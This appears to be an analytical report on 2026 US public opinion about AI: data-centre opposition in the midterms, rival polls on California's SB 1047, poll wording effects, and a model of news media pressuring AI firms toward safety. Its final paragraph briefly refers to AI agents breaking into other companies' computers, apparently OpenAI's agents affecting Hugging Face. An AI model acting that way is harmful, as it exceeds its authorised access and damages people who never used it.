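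Reporters at the time also saw politicians following the public. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that political energy was "slowly beginning to catch up to voter anger" and that few politicians supported a pause or a ban. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August, candidates in both parties were racing to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted. The Tech Oversight Project, which would like to give the ads a lot of credit, points out that campaigns poll voters and test messages before they pay for airtime, which means they choose messages that voters already like.

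The timing rules out campaign advertising as the main cause of the opposition, but other negative messages may still have had an effect. News stories, activists' posts and conversations between neighbours all reached people long before the ads did, and so did higher electricity bills.

The ads may have persuaded people who already disliked data centres to blame Republicans for them. Each party spent about $22 million from January to August, and then Democrats spent far more. In an exit poll by Hart Research, voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). Climate Power, an advocacy group that opposes the Republicans' energy policy, released that result. Democrats also led on almost every other issue, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats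 had edge* (2026), so they might have led on this one without any ads.

Academic researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link held after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics, according to their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). But this may not mean that the issue changed votes, since people who had turned against Trump could have turned against data centres because he promoted them. The link also existed before most of the ads had run.

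The exit polls suggest otherwise. Most Republicans did not want a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. For these voters, party loyalty outweighed a candidate's unpopular position on data centres.

The ads had the best chance of changing a result in Ohio, because only one party's campaigns ran them there. Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. At the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, the Democrats' $28 million would have gained about 140,000 votes, spread over every Ohio race in which they ran such ads. Brown's margin alone was almost 200,000 votes, if four million people voted. Without data centres as a subject, Democrats would have spent the money on ads about something else, such as food prices, so the subject made a difference only to the extent that these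 ads worked better than the alternatives.

Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, whose poll found wide opposition to data centres in the state, told Fox 2 Detroit that it was "difficult to draw a direct causal line to candidate losses" (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). It was also a very bad year for Republicans. Most voters thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, according to CBS News (2026).

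A researcher could get closer to an answer by studying television markets that cross state lines. People in a county across the border from Ohio would have seen many of Ohio's ads without having Brown or Husted on their ballot. If they had turned against data centres more than their neighbours in the next television market, the ads would be a likely cause.

### Whether the anger helps AI safety

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' worries about "being replaced by AI", energy prices and corrupt "oligarchs". The exit polls partly support him, because people who thought AI did more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres.

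But when the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, most did not mention AI. About 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who objects to noise or water use has no particular reason to support safety tests for AI models.

The policies that came out of the election also leave AI's capabilities unaddressed. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, wants a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. None of those laws would need to address what the AI inside the buildings can do. Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will have addressed the most common complaint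 in the ads and can go on training the same models.

A shortage of data centres could still slow AI development, which many safety advocates want. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned American capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres, according to Stanciuc. Other analysts expect companies to move some projects to states with fewer restrictions. Even if zoning disputes do cause delays, they don't give anyone the power to inspect AI models.

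Campaigns ran hardly any ads about AI safety, so there is little sign that data-centre ads displaced them. Displacement is a greater danger in legislatures, where lawmakers could pass a bill on electricity prices and tell voters that they have dealt with AI. This would reverse the old complaint that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms, because an immediate harm would take up time that safety advocates want lawmakers to spend on a future one.

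The vote may, however, have made politicians less afraid of the industry. Leading the Future had tried to make an example of Alex Bores, and the cryptocurrency industry had helped to defeat Brown in 2024, but Brown won in 2026 while attacking data centres. Legislators who see that voters reward a fight with technology companies may be more willing to support testing too. This is probably the election's most valuable result for safety advocates, though they will have to connect data centres to testing themselves.

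### What each party concluded

Democrats and their allies concluded that regulating technology wins votes. Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar called the revolt against data centres an "early tremor" of a much bigger upheaval over AI. The head of the League of Conservation Voters said Husted lost his seat because he supported tax breaks. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that the party analyst David Shor told a conference in Denver, "we're watching the birth of a new political issue".

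The Democratic organisation Tomorrow Together is already preparing for AI issues beyond data centres. It spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation, and has now set aside $1.1 million for research on how to talk to voters about AI. Its chief program officer, Maddie Kriger, said the group wanted to be prepared for "more and worse AI incidents". These groups have a reason to exaggerate, since they want the party to adopt their issue and donors to fund it.

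In August, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee sent leading AI companies a memo warning that Democrats' attacks in Ohio were working. If Husted lost and data centres got the blame, the committee wrote, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one" (Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026)). It told the companies to show Ohioans who benefits from data centres and who pays for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the memo a "desperate plea" for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign. Trump also thought data centres had an image problem and said they could use "a little public relations help", according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*.

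The industry roughly followed the memo's advice. Build American AI began running commercials about electricians and engineers in Ohio less than three weeks after the memo became public, but Husted still lost. His loss does not prove that better advertising cannot work, because the group spent much less than the Democrats and started after opinion had hardened.

Other Republicans decided the policy was the problem. A party operative told NPR that the most popular answer was to allow data centres as long as they paid for their own energy. Abbott, who had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", ordered a halt to new permits in September. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only" and beat him. He may have changed his mind too late, or he may have lost in such a bad year whatever he did. Trump did not change his mind, and days after the election he threatened to penalise American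 companies that build their data centres overseas.

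## Whether public support for oversight survives counter-arguments

Hardly any campaign ads defended data centres in 2026, so the election did not show how well support for AI rules holds up when voters hear opposing arguments. A 2024 dispute in California is more informative, because AI companies and investors fought hard against a safety bill and each side promoted polls about it.

### California's SB 1047

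State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered developers that spent over $10 million on fine-tuning such a model, which means training it further. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to:

- have a way to shut the model down completely before starting to train it
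- write, publish and follow a safety plan that included tests for dangerous abilities
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

According to The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, Wiener often pointed out that every leading AI company had already made voluntary safety commitments. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored the bill, said that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

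Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies" in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Other opponents said SB 1047 would hurt start-ups and open-source developers and drive companies out of California. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, later a main donor to Leading the Future, led a campaign against it. But Elon Musk endorsed it, and Anthropic wrote that the benefits of an amended version "likely outweigh its costs".

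The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security".

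### Rival polls on the same bill

In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that 59% of Californians supported the bill. A month later, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported that only 28% did. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, promoted the second poll.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, and critics had complained about its polls. In response, it wrote a new poll in September with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

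| Poll | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | "would require that companies that develop advanced AI conduct safety tests and create liability" | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | "require small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | "would establish new requirements for developers of large AI models in California" | 62% | 25% |

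Each poll questioned about 1,000 people. Opinion is very unlikely to have fallen by 31 points in a month and then risen by 34, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

The July question gave arguments from both sides, including the charge that supporters were fearmongering. The August question gave only arguments against the bill and did not mention safety tests. Just before it, respondents read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years, more than half the number the state already had.

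A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Wiener said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". He had the better case, because a company that spends $100 million training one model is hardly a small start-up. The $10 million rule for fine-tuning could have covered a well-funded start-up, but few people would call that company small either. Even with this wording, opponents did not reach a majority.

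Ball's involvement makes the September poll the most credible of the three. Support weakened in that poll as voters learned more about the opposition. Voters favoured the bill by 62% to 25% after a short summary of each side's case. When asked whose arguments they agreed with more, they sided with supporters by 54% to 28%. That lead shrank to 48% against 33% when voters were told the names of prominent people on each side, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Musk for the bill and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi against it. The three questions differed slightly, so the fall from a 37-point lead to a 15-point one is only a rough measure of the counter-arguments' effect.

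None of the three descriptions of the bill included Newsom's main objection, which was that it covered only the largest models. The August question included a warning that the bill would burden small companies.

### How much the question matters in 2026

By June 2026 the AI Policy Institute was asking about federal rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its survey of 1,007 likely voters nationwide, asked about oversight in eight ways. Some questions made people choose between two approaches, while others asked whether they supported a single proposal.

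| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
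| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Support ranged from 59% to 78%, a spread of 19 points, although the poll's margin of error was 4.2 points. That margin covers only chance differences in who answered. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about six points between two separate samples of this size, so the 19-point spread must come mostly from the questions. Publishing one of these numbers with "plus or minus 4.2" makes public opinion look more settled than it is.

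The questions described different policies, so wording doesn't explain all of the spread. A voter could sensibly want safety standards for AI companies without wanting a federal agency to test models for national security.

The 78% comes from a question with a weak opposing option. The "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, but serious opponents of new AI rules usually argue that existing consumer-protection and liability laws already cover companies. Respondents also preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, a choice closer to the real dispute, since the White House agreed in September that companies would police themselves.

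In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. For this question, people agreed or disagreed with a statement instead of choosing between two policies. Some people tend to agree with any statement because agreeing is polite and takes less thought, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias.

A pollster can detect people's tendency to agree with any statement by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 86% of one half agreed that powerful AI needs an off switch, and 20% of the other half agreed that it does not. The figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of people would agree with whichever statement they were given.

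A bias of that size would not overturn a majority of 86% to 6%. The bigger problem is that the statement didn't mention how the switch would work, what it would cost or what might go wrong if a company shut down a system that hospitals relied on. The figure shows that few people object to the idea of human control, but a legislator can't use it to estimate how many voters would back a particular law.

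#### Bans depend on the alternative

Support for stricter measures depends especially on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules.

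A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until developers could prove it safe. Many of them may have wanted something done about AI and been willing to accept less than a pause.

The AI Policy Institute, which says its mission includes pressing lawmakers to act, recruited its sample from people who had signed up to answer online surveys. It reports that the polling company YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. Polls by organisations that don't campaign on the issue also find majorities in favour of slowing down or regulating AI.

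In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC found almost the same share, 64%, although it conducted its interviews on 24–28 September, after Jacob Coxon's warning had been widely reported (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

The Pew and AP-NORC polls differ too much to show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same after the September alarm. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% of its respondents chose it. Among the rest, 75% said "too quickly", compared with 65% of AP-NORC's respondents.

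The results of the five surveys that Roser compared also depended on the answer options. In Pew's, 37% chose a middle answer, which left few people on the positive side, but the negative side still led in all five. Differences in fair wording seem to change the size of the lead but not which side leads. The result reversed only with a question as one-sided as the August 2024 one.

### Safety against a lead over China

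In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI rules against America's lead over China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose that lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

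The company had asked a similar question in March 2025 and got a similar answer. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but they still chose safety over the race when they had to pick one.

Two other polls suggest the same. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reported. AP-NORC respondents could rate every goal as very important, so they did not have to choose between them.

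The argument about China therefore seems to fail with most voters when a pollster summarises it in a sentence. But a campaign could describe a Chinese cyberattack or a lost factory, repeat the message for months and have politicians whom Republicans trust deliver it. No published poll shows how support for rules would hold up after such a campaign.

### Making people choose between safety and innovation

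A conjoint experiment tests what people value by making them choose between packages whose features researchers vary at random. One package might be a set of AI rules that protects people's safety, comes from government and applies in one country. The other might promote innovation, come from technology companies and apply internationally. A person could choose the first package for any of those three reasons, but over thousands of random pairs the other features balance out. If people still choose the packages that protect safety more often than those that promote innovation, safety must be part of the reason.

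Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals and chose one from each pair: three pairs were about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short account of AI's benefits and risks in that field. This is closer to a real debate than a question that mentions only one side.

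People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates their preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. In the other 57%, where people had to choose between safety and innovation, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), which means they chose safety roughly 60% of the time and innovation 40%.

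That majority is clear but much smaller than the 78% to 8% majority for standards over no regulation. Many people who favour oversight evidently also value innovation, which cannot show up in their answers to a question that involves no trade-off.

Preferences about who should write the rules were weaker still. Proposals from government beat those from technology companies by only about three points. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between the two, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies.

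Respondents in every country favoured safety over innovation, most clearly in Britain, Germany and the United States. The preference was modest in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Americans preferred government to companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

The experiment still did not specify what people would give up for safety. Someone who would give up "technological innovation" in a survey might not give up a new cancer drug or a job at a nearby laboratory. Participants also could not choose to have no regulation. But when they rated each proposal separately, even the less popular types scored above the midpoint of the scale, so not many participants were choosing between two proposals they disliked.

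### Broad support is not the same as strong support

Many different kinds of people in the United States support oversight of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8% of all respondents said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% wanted more regulation.

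Support is strong if people keep it when it costs them something, or when a politician they like takes the other side. The evidence for this is weaker. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company ran and paid for itself in June, found that 89% would make companies publish their safety-test results. More than half of all respondents supported this strongly. But they had to choose between supporting and opposing it. When Verasight allowed people to say they had no view, many did:

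- 35% were not sure whether government or companies should have the final say in disputes over safety.
- 33% could not judge why AI companies propose regulations.
- 56% did not know enough to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe.

People who know so little can change their minds when they learn more. In the Fox News poll, voters who agreed on caution split almost evenly over whether the industry (28%), the states (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI. A campaign against a bill can argue that it gives power to the wrong people without having to argue that AI is harmless.

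Such a campaign could also draw on public suspicion of AI companies. In Verasight's survey, 43% said the rules that AI companies propose for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they mainly protected the public. This suspicion helps advocates who want government to write the rules, but opponents could use it against a bill that Anthropic endorses by calling the bill regulatory capture, as David Sacks did.

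Young voters are less supportive of mandatory review than older ones. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 50% of voters under 35 preferred it to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

Party loyalty could also weaken public support for oversight. In the seven-country study, left–right ideology made no difference to the kind of AI rules people preferred, but it may matter more once a specific law is in the news. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German government survey from June 2023, when the European Union was debating its AI Act. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate and on which parties they intended to vote for.

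American opinion could split in the same way. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap is very large, even though it was the smallest for any issue in the survey. If Trump made opposition to AI rules a test of loyalty, many Republicans who now support them might change their minds.

### From opinion to law

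Public opinion influences policy, but a majority is often not enough. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the research in 2003 and concluded that opinion usually has a substantial effect, especially when an issue is salient. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each American state on 39 policies in areas such as abortion and health care. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and salience was among the main influences on whether it did.

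An invented example shows why salience matters so much. In a state with a million voters, 700,000 support an AI safety bill and 200,000 oppose it. Only 1% of supporters would decide their vote on the issue, but 5% of opponents would, perhaps because they work for technology companies. A legislator who votes for the bill gains 7,000 votes and loses 10,000. Opposing the bill is then the safer choice even though most voters support it, and even without attack ads.

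In a July 2024 poll, 59% of Californians supported SB 1047, but only 47% wanted their own representatives to vote for it. While 38% said they would be more likely to re-elect a representative who backed the bill, 16% said less likely and 47% said it would make no difference. People also tend to overstate how much a representative's vote on a single bill would influence them. Governor Newsom could therefore veto the bill without much fear of voters, and his veto message does not mention public opinion.

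Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, which outline a system of independent audits. California adopted several parts of the popular bill within two years of the veto, after companies had time to influence the details. Public support probably helped, as did Wiener's persistence and more capable AI, but nobody has separated their effects.

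Public opposition may have helped to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a 2025 budget bill. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 59% of voters opposed the ban, as did 50% of Republicans. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, also opposed it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, but Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected, and senators may have listened more to them than to polls. By June 2026 only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute, but the industry's main super PAC was still campaigning for a federal standard to override state laws.

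AI became a more prominent issue in 2026, mostly because of data centres, and this should make politicians pay more attention to what voters want. However, neither party has a clear incentive to act first. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A party could try to win over that 39%, but it might conclude that voters would give it no credit for a new law.

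Officials' preferences may also differ slightly from voters'. Most legislators have high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs, and in the seven-country study, people in this group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else did.

### Could news coverage do the work of a law?

Even if legislators do nothing, the public could influence AI companies by refusing to use unsafe products. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues built a mathematical model of this in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025). The Future of Life Institute contributed a small grant for a workshop, and most of the other funders were public research bodies.

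In the model, a company can make a safe product, which costs extra, or an unsafe one. Users gain from a safe product and lose from an unsafe one, but they can't tell which is which. They can accept every product, refuse every product or follow a news outlet. A good outlet investigates companies and is usually right, but users pay for it. A bad outlet is free but right only half the time. Over time, companies and users copy whichever strategies do best.

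The table shows what a company earns in each situation for one set of values from the study. Each customer is worth 0.4 to the company, safety costs 0.1, and the good outlet is right 90% of the time.

| What users do | Safe company earns | Unsafe company earns |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Follow the bad outlet | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Follow the good outlet | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Refuse everything | −0.10 | 0 |

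Safety is profitable for a company only when enough users follow accurate news. If all users follow the good outlet, safety is profitable when (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the outlet is right, *b* is the value of a customer and *c* is the extra cost of safety. If *b* is 0.4, a company will pay up to 0.32 for safety when the outlet is right 90% of the time, but only up to 0.08 when it is right 60% of the time.

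In the model, once almost every company is safe, users can save money if they stop paying for news and accept everything. Unsafe companies then return, and users need the good outlet again. This cycle can continue indefinitely.

The outcome also depends on the starting mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, and in 38.6% of them every company became unsafe and every user refused to buy. In a second version of the model, companies and users sometimes tried a new strategy at random, and they recovered even after this collapse.

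The model assumes that each user follows one outlet and that outlets make mistakes but have no bias. Real readers get contradictory stories from many sources, and Upworthy's editors chose headlines for clicks rather than accuracy. The model also leaves out governments, so it cannot show whether news coverage leads to laws.

Its most important assumption is that an unsafe product harms only the person who uses it. That is roughly true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since a patient who reads about the danger can stop using it. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or breaks into other companies' computers can harm people who never used it. Hugging Face could not have protected itself from OpenAI's agents by refusing to buy OpenAI's products.
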